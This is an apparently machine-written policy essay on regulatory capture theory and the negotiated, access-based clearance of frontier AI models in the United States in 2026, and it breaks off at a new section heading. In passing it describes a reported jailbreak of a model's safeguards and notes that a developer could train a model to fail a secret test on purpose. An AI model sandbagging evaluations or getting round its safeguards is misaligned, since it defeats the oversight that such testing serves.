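# Safety approval by negotiation: lobbying access, regulatory capture and the release of AI models

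## What is access-based approval, and what would count as capture?

Under approval regulation, a firm may not sell or release a product until a public authority clears it. Industrialised democracies regulate prescription drugs this way, and many do the same for medical devices, power plants or bars that serve alcohol. In 2026 the United States came to handle the release of frontier AI models in a similar way, largely through talks between developers and officials. Frontier models are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones available.

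An authority can approve a product by applying published rules or by negotiating with the firm. Suppose two firms want to sell the same kind of infusion pump, a device that feeds medicine into a patient's vein. Alder's pump passes the authority's published test, which allows at most one fault in 10,000 hours of use, and Alder gets clearance on the date the rules set. Birch's pump works differently and the test does not fit it, so Birch's executives meet the officials six times over the spring. They agree on extra monitoring, a limit of 50 hospitals in the first year and a June launch. Birch also gets clearance, but nobody outside those meetings could have worked out the terms in advance.

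Birch had access, meaning direct contact with the officials who decide, through meetings, calls, briefings or a seat where they discuss the rules. When such contact is private and outside the public record of a case, lawyers call it ex parte contact. Lobbying is a paid or organised effort to influence officials. If Birch hired a former official to arrange its meetings, it lobbied for its access. If the authority rang Birch to understand the pump, Birch had access without lobbying. A trade group can also lobby without access, for example by sending an agency many letters without ever meeting its officials.

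Stringency is how much evidence of safety, and which safeguards, an authority demands before it clears a product. The example doesn't show which firm faced the more stringent review, since one fault in 10,000 hours may be a weak test and the officials may have negotiated strict terms with Birch. Access-based approval is clearance whose terms or timing depend more on talks with officials than on published criteria. It comes in degrees, since reviewers ask applicants questions even in the most rule-bound system.

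Researchers offer two broad explanations of why talks with officials help a firm. The firm may give officials facts they lack (the information channel). Or officials may do the firm favours in return for support, such as campaign money or public praise (the exchange channel).

### Who steers the regulator

The economist George Stigler gave the exchange view its classic form in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which then operates mainly for that industry's benefit. Firms lack the state's power to coerce, so industries turn to it for subsidies, control over the entry of rivals, curbs on substitute products and help in fixing prices. Stigler expected them to prefer control of entry to cash subsidies, because new firms would enter to share the money. He cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a new trunk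 airline to start since the board was created in 1938. One limit he saw was that politics gives small firms more weight than the market does. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners got quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest got 3.8 percent. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although readers have come to identify the article with the idea.

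Stigler also left his followers a rule of inference. Announced goals can mislead, he held, so analysts should deduce the purpose of a regulation from who actually gains by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject that rule. They define regulatory capture as a result or process in which an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interests. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore:

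- give a model of the public interest that critics could show to be wrong,
- show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry's interest, and
- show that the industry sought the shift, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the statutes that a legislature has passed and the courts have upheld as a practical measure of the public interest.

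Some famous evidence of capture does not meet this standard. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president, advising him not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act because the commission it had created would come to share the railroads' views. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss answer that it contains only a prediction by a man with an interest in the matter, and is not direct evidence of what the commission later did. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band, and later writers blamed incumbent stations that wanted to keep rivals off the air. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, report that a re-examination found no evidence of improper pressure from broadcasters, and that listeners and manufacturers had also supported the decision.

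Current claims about AI run into the same difficulty. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies Stigler's reasoning to technology law and expects "the Googles and Facebooks of the world" to shape the rules meant to constrain them, because they gain a lot from favourable rules while the public's losses are thinly spread. This establishes a motive, which Carpenter and Moss say is not enough to show capture. They concede that their standard may lead analysts to miss real cases. That risk is greatest where firms and officials settle matters in private, since proof of intent may never be written down. It increases further if, as Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, capture often needs no corruption and works through gaps in expertise, staff who move between industry and government, and control of the agenda.

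Capture also varies in strength. Moss and Carpenter subtract a regulation's costs (K) and the loss that capture inflicts (C) from its benefits (B). Capture is weak if B − K − C stays above the cutoff below which the public would do better with another policy or none, and strong if it falls below that cutoff. Suppose a regime for approving pumps has benefits of 100 and costs of 60, and the cutoff is zero. Capture that causes a loss of 30 is weak, and the regime is still worth having while reformers repair it. Capture that causes a loss of 50 is strong, and the public would be better off if the government abolished the regime or started again. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare. The loss can arise in opposite ways. In entry-barrier capture, which was Stigler's concern, firms get rules that keep rivals out. In corrosive capture, they get weaker rules or slacker enforcement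 and save the cost of complying.

Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, start from facts that are hard to reconcile with the exchange channel. Lobbyists in the US Congress concentrate on legislators who already agree with them. The median gift from a political action committee, a body that collects campaign money for an interest group, has stayed well under $1,000. One careful study of farm-bill votes implied that farm groups had won votes with extra contributions of $180 in 1985 and $130 in 1990. Legislators also give generous access to think tanks that have neither money nor voters to trade. Hall and Deardorff conclude that lobbying is usually a subsidy. Legislators lack the staff time to pursue all their goals, so lobbyists give policy analysis and labour to those who already share their aims, which helps them make more progress without changing their minds.

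Their theory is about legislators, but applying it to safety reviewers takes only a small extra step. A reviewer who already leans towards clearing Birch's pump, and has forty other files open, will finish sooner if Birch sends two engineers and a complete hazard analysis. The information channel therefore includes saved labour as well as new facts, and it favours companies that can afford the engineers, even when every document is accurate.

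Fred McChesney (2002), in *“Pay to Play” Politics Examined, with Lessons for Campaign-Finance Reform*, argues that officials often make the first move, whereas in the accounts so far the firm does. They threaten a harm and collect support for dropping it. He calls this rent extraction, as opposed to rent creation, where a firm pays for a favour such as a legal cartel. If Congress proposes a tax of $1 on a six-pack of beer, brewers will pay up to the amount they stand to lose to have it dropped. Illinois legislators called proposals that existed to fetch such contributions "fetcher" bills. McChesney thinks licences lend themselves to the practice, and cites the conviction of a former Louisiana governor, Edwin Edwards, for taking payments in exchange for riverboat casino licences.

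Much of his evidence is newspaper anecdote, and he uses it to argue against limits on campaign giving, but the mechanism matters for any system of prior clearance. According to a review of his book for the Independent Institute, conditions favour extraction when supply is relatively inelastic, meaning that producers cannot easily cut back when conditions worsen. A firm that has spent its whole development budget and needs one signature is close to being in that position. If officials then extract support from it, the outcome may be bad for the public and still fall outside the Carpenter–Moss definition, because the intent came from the officials and not from the industry.

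### Why a large firm's success proves little

Now suppose Birch is a large company with thirty earlier devices on the market, and a newcomer, Cedar, applies with an equally good pump. Cedar waits 50% longer than Birch. Under Stigler's rule, an analyst would infer capture. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, tested that inference with a mathematical model in which no firm has political influence or better products. The regulator cares about its reputation for protecting consumers and feels pressure from patients who want treatments. Larger and older firms still have an advantage.

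The reason lies in how the regulator learns. It cannot easily take an approval back, so it keeps watching trials until the value of approving exceeds both the expected damage to its reputation and the value of learning more. The trials are noisy. After a review of length t, the uncertainty that remains about a product's danger is

S(t) = 1 / [ 1/(s + V) + t/σ² ]

Here s is the ordinary variation in danger among products, σ² is the noise in the trials, and V is the regulator's uncertainty about the firm itself, which shrinks with each product the firm submits. If s and σ² are both 1, and V is 0 for Birch and 1 for Cedar, the regulator's uncertainty falls to 0.5 at t = 1 for Birch's product and at t = 1.5 for Cedar's, even though it applies the same standard to both. Some firms with below-average safety records also get this head start, because the regulator already knows them well. Carpenter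 derives a further advantage for the first firm to submit a treatment for a disease, when patients have no alternative and press hardest for approval, and firms with more capital are often first.

Familiarity is one innocent explanation among several. Birch may make safer pumps, in which case its size is a fair signal of quality. It may also supply better information. Moss and Carpenter summarise an argument by the political scientist Nolan McCarty that in complex fields decisions can seem to favour industry even when regulators pursue the public interest, because firms hold the specialised knowledge. Relying on that knowledge may still serve the public better than a ban or no regulation. Alternatively, Birch may have received favours. Each explanation should produce different evidence.

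| Why the large firm does better | What the evidence should look like |
|---|---|
| Its products are better | The gap closes when analysts compare products that prove equally safe in use |
| The reviewer knows it better | The gap closes when analysts compare firms with equal numbers of past submissions, and narrows as a review gets longer |
| It supplies better information | Contact helps most where officials lack data of their own, and helps applicants who have nothing to trade |
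| It gets favours | Speed or easy terms follow contributions or public support, and change when the officials in charge change |

Carpenter's own test counts a firm's past submissions, but each submission also gave the firm another round of meetings, so the count measures familiarity and access together. Large firms tend to have all of these advantages at once, and Carpenter expects familiarity to magnify any political advantage a firm already has. The most useful evidence comes from events that change one possible cause and leave the others as they were. When a politician whom Birch has supported leaves office, for example, Birch's pumps and data stay the same. If the same reviewers then start to take longer over its files, the most likely cause is the loss of political favours. If the reviewers left too, lost familiarity would explain the delay equally well.

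### Four claims that can come apart

Critics of access-based approval say that it favours incumbents (firms already established in the market and known to the regulator), makes approval less stringent, shuts out smaller and foreign developers, and lets a government reward its friends and punish its critics. People often call all of these "capture", but a regime can have one of the faults without the others.

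Strict regulation can easily be biased too. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes how the economist Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory, came to a less absolute view of it. The US Food and Drug Administration's requirement that drugs be proven safe and effective may benefit health on balance, but large firms can bear its costs far more easily than small innovators. The bank-safety rules that Congress passed in 2010 had a similar side effect, as many smaller banks left the market.

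In the pump example, one of these claims can be true without the others. Suppose the authority requires a $20 million trial from every applicant. The trial costs Birch one percent of its $2 billion annual sales, while Cedar, which has raised $15 million, never applies. Patients get well-tested pumps from fewer makers, so the regime is strict and biased. Whether it is also captured depends on whether Birch pushed for the trial to the public's detriment. If the authority instead waives the trial for anyone who asks, Cedar can enter the market, but the regime becomes less strict.

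Officials can also show favouritism without weakening the written rules. If they resent Alder's chief executive, they can hold Alder to the full published test while negotiating a shorter one with Birch. Each demand on Alder would be lawful and defensible on its own. An outsider could detect the punishment only by comparing Alder's file with Birch's, and Birch settled its terms in meetings that left no public record.

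## How are frontier AI models cleared for release in the United States?

No federal statute requires developers to get permission before releasing an AI model. Yet in June and July 2026, public access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI depended on talks with the government. A legal order forced Anthropic to withdraw a model it had already released, and the company negotiated its return. OpenAI limited the launch of its new model at the government's request and waited for officials to agree before offering it widely. Officials reportedly finished a written procedure for such cases in early August, but the government has not published it. Outsiders have to infer how the process works from an executive order, company statements, a letter, social media posts and reporters' unnamed sources.

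### From private caution to a presidential order

The sequence began on 7 April, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video-processing code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic did not plan to sell the model to the general public. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Microsoft, Apple and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers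 had similar tools. It was also discussing the model with US officials.

In April, the developer chose who could use its model. By June, officials were more involved in that choice. On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes this step to several weeks of collaboration with its existing partners, the security industry, maintainers of open-source software and the US government.

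The government already tested models before release through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On 5 May, CAISI announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can test the model's underlying capabilities. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements support testing in classified settings. NIST said the purpose was to share information and drive "voluntary product improvements", and did not mention any power to hold back a release. The James Madison Institute,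 a free-market think tank in Florida, noted at the time that Anthropic and OpenAI had submitted models for such tests since 2024.

The White House was meanwhile preparing a broader order. According to Tech Policy Press, some officials had publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the Food and Drug Administration, which clears drugs before companies may sell them. President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but postponed it, saying publicly that he disliked "certain aspects" of it. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, adds that he reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders.

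The president signed a narrower text on 2 June. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a "voluntary framework" through which developers could show the government their most capable models before releasing them. The section on the framework ends with a clause that it must not be read as authorizing "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used a different law to take two models off the market.

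### Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6

In early June Anthropic released Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of a more powerful model called Mythos 5. For weeks before the release, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had worked with the company to try to break Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government sent a letter on 12 June citing national security powers and ordering the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

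The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a method of getting round a model's safeguards, and that they had given the company only verbal evidence of it. As Anthropic understood it, the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. The company replied that the flaws found this way were minor and already known, that other public models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them too, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. This is Anthropic's account, and the company had a great deal of money at stake. The evidence that officials relied on is not public. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the order "apparently" resulted from a jailbreak report from Amazon.

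The order required Anthropic to obtain US approval before foreign nationals could use Fable or Mythos, and lawyers doubted its legal basis. Export-control law lets the Commerce Department restrict transfers of sensitive technology to foreigners, and Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented extension of that law to merely using a model. An essay for the Harvard Law Review's blog on executive power found that the law fit the order poorly. The bureau that administers the rules has said that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it, and a model's answers do not exist until somebody asks for them. The department could in principle have put the models themselves on its control list, but the category that would have covered a model's trained parameters was to come from a Biden-era rule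 that Trump officials rescinded in May 2025.

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding but complied, and it negotiated instead of waiting for a court to rule. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the talks had made significant progress and that Mythos 5 could go to "certain trusted partners". Fortune (2026) carried the report by Bloomberg News, which had seen the letter. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributes the decision to security commitments Anthropic had made. It was still unclear that day what those commitments changed in the product, especially on access by foreign nationals, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available to everyone again on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned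 only to a select group of American organisations that the federal government had approved, as AP's *Trump Administration Lifts Restrictions on Anthropic's Claude Models* (2026) reported.

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group, although no legal order was involved. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the think tank Center for American Progress, quotes the company's announcement. In it, OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities, and was starting with a limited preview "at their request". Sam Altman, the chief executive, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

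Public evidence does not confirm a report that Lutnick personally cleared the first customers for GPT-5.6. OpenAI wrote that the partners' "participation has been shared with the government", which could describe anything from a courtesy list to a request for permission. Axios referred to "a small set of approved customers", and the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) wrote that the administration had asked OpenAI to limit the first release, but neither account establishes that Lutnick approved the customers. His documented role concerns Anthropic. He wrote the letter on Mythos 5, and when Fable returned he posted on X that his office had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". He may have handled both companies' lists in the same week.

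The Fable and Mythos clearances closely fit the definition of access-based approval. No published criterion would have let an outsider predict that Fable would return after 18 days or that Mythos would stay restricted when Fable did not. GPT-5.6 also fits if OpenAI could not comfortably turn down the request, but the White House and its critics disagree about whether it could.

### What the review consists of

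These episodes all happened before the agencies' 60 days were up, so they are evidence of how officials act but offer little evidence of what the framework says. The framework was due around 1 August. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration reportedly finished it in early August and declined to make it public. The order that commissioned the framework is still the best documentary guide to its contents.

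| Part of the review | What Executive Order 14409 provides | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those whose "advanced cyber capabilities" reach a threshold in a classified test | The test and the threshold |
| Who decides that a model is covered | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), in consultation with the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and other officials | How they settle disagreements, and whether a developer may contest the result |
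| Length | Government access for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners | How long the partner stage may last |
| Staff | Insider-risk, confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements on the government's access | Which officials may handle a model, and which company employees may read the framework |
| Trusted partners | The developer and the government select them together | The criteria and the names |
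| Refusal | No penalty and no appeal | Whether the framework adds either |

The order's window of up to 30 days comes before a model is released to trusted partners, who get it before the public. News reports commonly call it a review before release, which can be misread as meaning public release. A developer that wants hospitals and banks to have a covered model on 1 October could give it to the government as early as 1 September. The order sets no date for public release, so that depends on what the developer and the officials agree. For GPT-5.6, the partner stage lasted at least twelve days.

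The order's coverage is also narrower than the public debate suggests. A model counts only if it is good enough at hacking, so one that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a pathogen would fall outside the order's wording. The Center for American Progress, by contrast, describes covered models as frontier models in the usual, general-purpose sense. Officials may have widened the scope in the framework, but the public cannot check.

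The order makes the NSA responsible for the designation and lists the Commerce Department among the bodies to be consulted. In June, however, Commerce imposed the controls, negotiated with Anthropic and announced the outcome, because it holds the export-control powers. A developer relying on the order would therefore have prepared to deal with the wrong officials.

HSF Kramer observed in July that the government had released none of the procedures, standards or definitions. Little had changed by October. In *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, lists what remained unknown, including which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last point matters in practice because Britain's institute was among those that tested Fable before launch.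 By 6 October Anthropic was also offering a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who qualified through its own verification programme. Its notice does not mention the framework or indicate whether the model had been through a government review.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In the autumn the administration added a second arrangement, on how companies police themselves. On 29 September Trump hosted the heads of the main developers at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that it asks for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent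 board oversight. It also refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters that it was only "a start", while Sacks welcomed it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

The four layers, as reported, do not include government clearance, so the accord neither replaced nor explained the June framework. The accord's six signers include Nvidia, which was not one of the three companies in the May announcement, but not Microsoft, which signed a testing agreement in May.

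On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names its leaders as the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson. Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, are vice chairs. The force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that members agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, and that Michael took on a reporting system meant to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Members discussed no new laws or rules, but the force's leaders warned companies, without naming a penalty, that "delayed notification"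 and "inadequate corrective action" would "not be tolerated".

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the force met the signers and agreed some. The White House published them that evening, a few hours after Semafor had reported them from an unnamed official. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists SpaceX where the September reports have xAI, which SpaceX owns. Each company is to do the following:

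- by 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls;
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Companies pledge only to aim to hold the board meeting, so a company that aims to hold one and fails has still kept its promise. Each company hires its own auditor and writes its own standards. The pledges' deadlines make it possible for the first time to tell when a signer is late, but a late signer can still release a model.

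### Voluntary, or licensing in all but name?

According to the White House, the government has no licensing system for AI models. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet published with the June order, repeats the order's clause against licensing and adds that the administration is "not in the business of picking winners and losers". On this reading, the June framework is voluntary. Developers learn whether a model is dangerous, the country's defenders get an early look at it, and a company that declines to take part can release its model as before. The order's text supports this, since it contains no duty to submit a model, no penalty for refusing and no point at which an official approves or rejects a release.

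Critics call the result de facto licensing, meaning a voluntary review that firms do not feel free to refuse. Conner, writing for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, concedes that no single step creates a licensing regime but argues that the steps together amount to one. He bases this on the order of events. The administration promised in early June that nobody would need permission, ordered two models withdrawn ten days later, and two weeks after that asked OpenAI for a limited release. He sees the treatment of Anthropic as an implicit threat to every later developer. He also argues that the administration's history of bad relations with the company makes the motive suspect, a charge that has to be checked separately against the evidence on favouritism. He does not say that officials were wrong to act on Mythos, and he writes that another administration might have done the same.

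Earlier, in the week of the May agreements, the right-leaning James Madison Institute predicted that any regulatory choke point would become "a tool of political power" for later administrations. It preferred a proposal by the policy writers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier, under which developers would give CAISI access to models with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release. That closely resembles what the June order describes on paper, so the disagreement with the White House is largely over whether the practice has stayed voluntary.

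Transformer argued that the administration had long opposed licensing but had ended up with the worst version of it, an arbitrary system that acts after a model is already in use. On 16 June, the liberal Brennan Center (2026) suggested that the ban on Fable "may have provided a preview" of how the order would work.

The best evidence for the critics comes from officials and companies. Lutnick himself used the word "approve" for what his office had done with Fable. Altman's post shows that OpenAI gave up a launch it wanted. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) quotes OpenAI's view that such a process should not "become the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, including the people who defend computer systems. OpenAI would have had less reason to object publicly if it had thought it could simply decline.

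Still, the critics are inferring OpenAI's motive. Conner writes that OpenAI certainly took note of what had happened to Anthropic, which is likely, but the company did not give this as a reason. Developers sometimes restrict models without pressure, as Anthropic did in April with Mythos Preview, and OpenAI may have thought a short delay was worthwhile for good relations or better defences. The most informative case would be a developer that declined a request and released its model anyway, but Anthropic faced an order and OpenAI agreed to the request.

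The law helps developers less than it seems to. Just Security argues that a mandatory permit system would need either an existing statute, which the June order does not invoke, or a new one, and that courts would quickly block a system that had neither. That may well be right, and in principle it leaves a company free to refuse. But Anthropic had two products switched off and customers waiting, and a deal in under three weeks was worth more to it than a lawsuit with a good chance of success. This roughly fits McChesney's theory of rent extraction, in which a firm that cannot easily cut its losses has a strong reason to settle. It doesn't follow that officials demanded anything improper, but a doubtful legal power can still be effective so long as firms settle before any court rules on it.

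### The case for negotiating

There are serious reasons to handle these models by negotiation, at least for now. No statute covers their release, so officials who see a danger can either ask a company to wait or stretch a law that Congress wrote for something else. The request to OpenAI delayed the company's general sales by about two weeks, while the order to Anthropic took a product away from people already using it. If those are the options, most developers and users should prefer the request. Early talks can also prevent an order, because a problem is cheaper to fix before launch than after it.

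Another reason is that the technology changes quickly. Suppose that in April officials had written a rule requiring a 30-day review for any model that can find an unknown flaw in a major operating system. Within a year, ordinary coding assistants might meet that description, and reviewers would be spending their time on products whose release changed nothing. A model with a new and more dangerous ability could be released without review because nobody had thought to list that ability. NIST designed the May agreements to be flexible so that testers could respond quickly as the technology advanced. A formal rule would be more predictable but less flexible.

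The tests have to stay partly secret. A good test of hacking ability may contain a working attack on real software, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass, or to fail on purpose. Anthropic faced a small version of this problem when it announced Mythos Preview. Many of the flaws the model had found were still unrepaired, so the company published only cryptographic hashes of them, short codes that would let it prove later what it had known without revealing the details yet.

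The risk was also urgent. By June, Anthropic's first partners, about 50 organisations, had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws. Defenders can make repairs while they have such a tool and attackers do not. Officials can arrange a head start for hospitals and utilities by telephone, but they would take far longer to write a rule saying which hospitals qualify.

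Another advantage of talks is that they give officials information they could not otherwise get (the information channel). Developers give CAISI models with the safeguards removed and let it test products they may never sell. A company that expected each result to count against it in a licensing decision might send a tamer version, or take longer to send anything.

The need for secrecy justifies withholding test questions and perhaps the threshold, but officials could publish who decides, how long they may take and what a developer can do if it disagrees without helping attackers. Rapid technical change justifies revising the criteria often, but it is a poor reason to have no written criteria. The lack of a statute explains why officials improvised in June, but the administration could ask Congress to pass one. Anthropic, the company with the most experience of the improvised process, said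 in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Negotiation ended the Fable dispute in 18 days, which is fast for any regulator, but the dispute arose because the government and Anthropic had no shared measure of how serious a jailbreak must be to justify taking a model off the market. Officials treated one jailbreak as grounds for a ban, and Anthropic thought it trivial. When Fable returned, Anthropic proposed an industry-wide scale for scoring the severity of jailbreaks, which it had drawn up with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, according to its *Newsroom*. If officials adopted such a scale, both sides could judge the next jailbreak by a measure they had already accepted. But large developers would have written the scale, and one of them was apparently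 the source of the report that started the dispute.

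## What does contact with officials get a firm?

Fable came back on sale after 18 days of talks, but the Commerce Department might have lifted its order anyway, once it had looked harder at a jailbreak that Anthropic considered trivial. Researchers who study lobbying always face this difficulty, so they ask separately who gets a meeting, what the contact is worth, and whether the decision changes. The evidence is strongest on the first question and weakest on the last. Most of it also concerns members of the US Congress, who need votes and campaign money in a way that a safety reviewer does not.

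### Who gets the meeting

In the summer of 2013 the liberal campaign group CREDO Action wanted members of the House of Representatives to back a bill banning a chemical. In each of 191 districts it recruited around a dozen local supporters who had given money to political campaigns, and it emailed the district's representative to ask for a half-hour meeting. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, turned these requests into an experiment. They sorted the offices into groups of three similar ones and randomly chose one office in each group to be told that the visitors were "active political donors". The other two were told that the visitors were "concerned constituents". All the visitors were donors, and the emails were otherwise identical.

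| Most senior person the office offered | "Constituents" (127 offices) | "Donors" (64 offices) |
|---|---|---|
| The representative | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| The representative or the chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official, down to legislative director | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Similar shares of offices in the two groups agreed to some kind of meeting. The word "donors" mainly changed who attended. Eight of the 64 offices that read it offered a meeting with the representative or the chief of staff, compared with three of the other 127. The size of the advantage is uncertain because these numbers are small, but a gap like this would come up by chance in fewer than one trial in a hundred. The treatment was weak, since the email didn't say that the visitors had given to that particular representative. A company whose executives hand over large cheques in person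 probably gets at least as much access.

Kalla and Broockman leave open why the offices behaved this way. Staff may have hoped for a donation, or assumed that people who give money know more about policy or care more about the bill. Kalla and Broockman also cannot say whether the meetings helped the bill. Only nine representatives signed on to it during the study, the same share of each group, and the House never voted on it.

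In a related test, *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent public records requests to city governments in five states and found no evidence that donors had greater access. The two results may not conflict, because a records officer has a legal duty to answer whoever asks, while a representative's scheduler can turn anyone away. If that explains the difference, donors gain most where officials have discretion, and access-based approval gives officials a lot of it. The effect in the cities may also have been too small for the experiment to detect.

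### What a connection is worth

When a US senator leaves office, former aides who now work as lobbyists lose a contact in the Senate but keep their knowledge of policy. The economists Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen used this in 2012 to estimate what the contact was worth. As the review *Empirical Models of Lobbying* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2019) explains, the economists compared the incomes of lobbyists whose senator had left with those of former aides whose senator was still in office, before and after the departures. Income in the first group fell by 24 percent and stayed down. The loss was larger for lobbyists whose senator had sat on the powerful finance or appropriations committees, and statistically indistinguishable from zero for those without such ties. Former House aides showed no significant loss either.

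The comparison works only if senators leave for reasons unrelated to their former aides' business. Bombardini and Trebbi call this a strong assumption, because a senator may retire when the party's fortunes are declining, and lobbyists tied to that party would then lose clients anyway. Even if the 24 percent estimate is unbiased, it measures only what clients will pay for an introduction, and they may overrate what it gets them.

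A study of universities comes closer to measuring what the client receives. American universities lobby Congress for earmarks, which are grants that legislators assign to a named recipient. Each university keeps a fixed share of its grants for general costs, and the share varies between universities. A university that keeps more has a stronger reason to lobby, although its projects are no better. De Figueiredo and Silverman (2006) used these differences to isolate the effect of lobbying. When a university's senator or representative sat on an appropriations committee, an extra dollar of lobbying brought in between $4.52 and $5.24 of earmarks. Otherwise, the return was statistically indistinguishable from a dollar, so the university roughly broke even.

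Jeffrey Brown and Jiekun Huang used share prices to measure what firms gain from contact with officials. In the Obama White House's published visitor logs, they found 2,286 meetings between 2009 and 2015 with executives of companies in the S&P 1500, an index of US shares. ProMarket reports that executives visited in only 11.4 percent of the company-years in the sample, but that the visiting companies were large and accounted for about 40 percent of total market value. Companies that gave more to campaigns, lobbied more and already held more government contracts were more likely to get a meeting.

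According to CFO, a trade magazine, shares in the visiting companies returned about 0.865 percent more than expected from ten days before a meeting to forty days after it. For the average company in the sample, worth about $36 billion, that is roughly $310 million. Brown and Huang found no significant gain when a planned meeting did not take place. This is a useful check, since a company that sought a meeting because it was already doing well should have gained either way.

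Brown and Huang found some sources for the gain. They attribute to access about $34 million in extra profit from government contracts for the average company. The evidence for regulatory favours is much weaker. They found 0.036 more favourable news stories about regulation per company in the year after a visit, or about one more story for every 28 companies.

Their last test used the election of November 2016, which few investors expected Donald Trump to win. Companies with access to the Obama White House were about to lose their contacts there, while their products, staff and factories stayed the same. Over the next three days their shares trailed the market by between 0.8 and 1.3 percent. The loss of access could explain this, but so could the loss of policies that these companies and Obama had both wanted. General Electric's chief executive visited 22 times, but the company also favoured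 Obama's plan for trading carbon permits, so its shareholders would have had reason to worry even without those visits.

### Whether the decision changes

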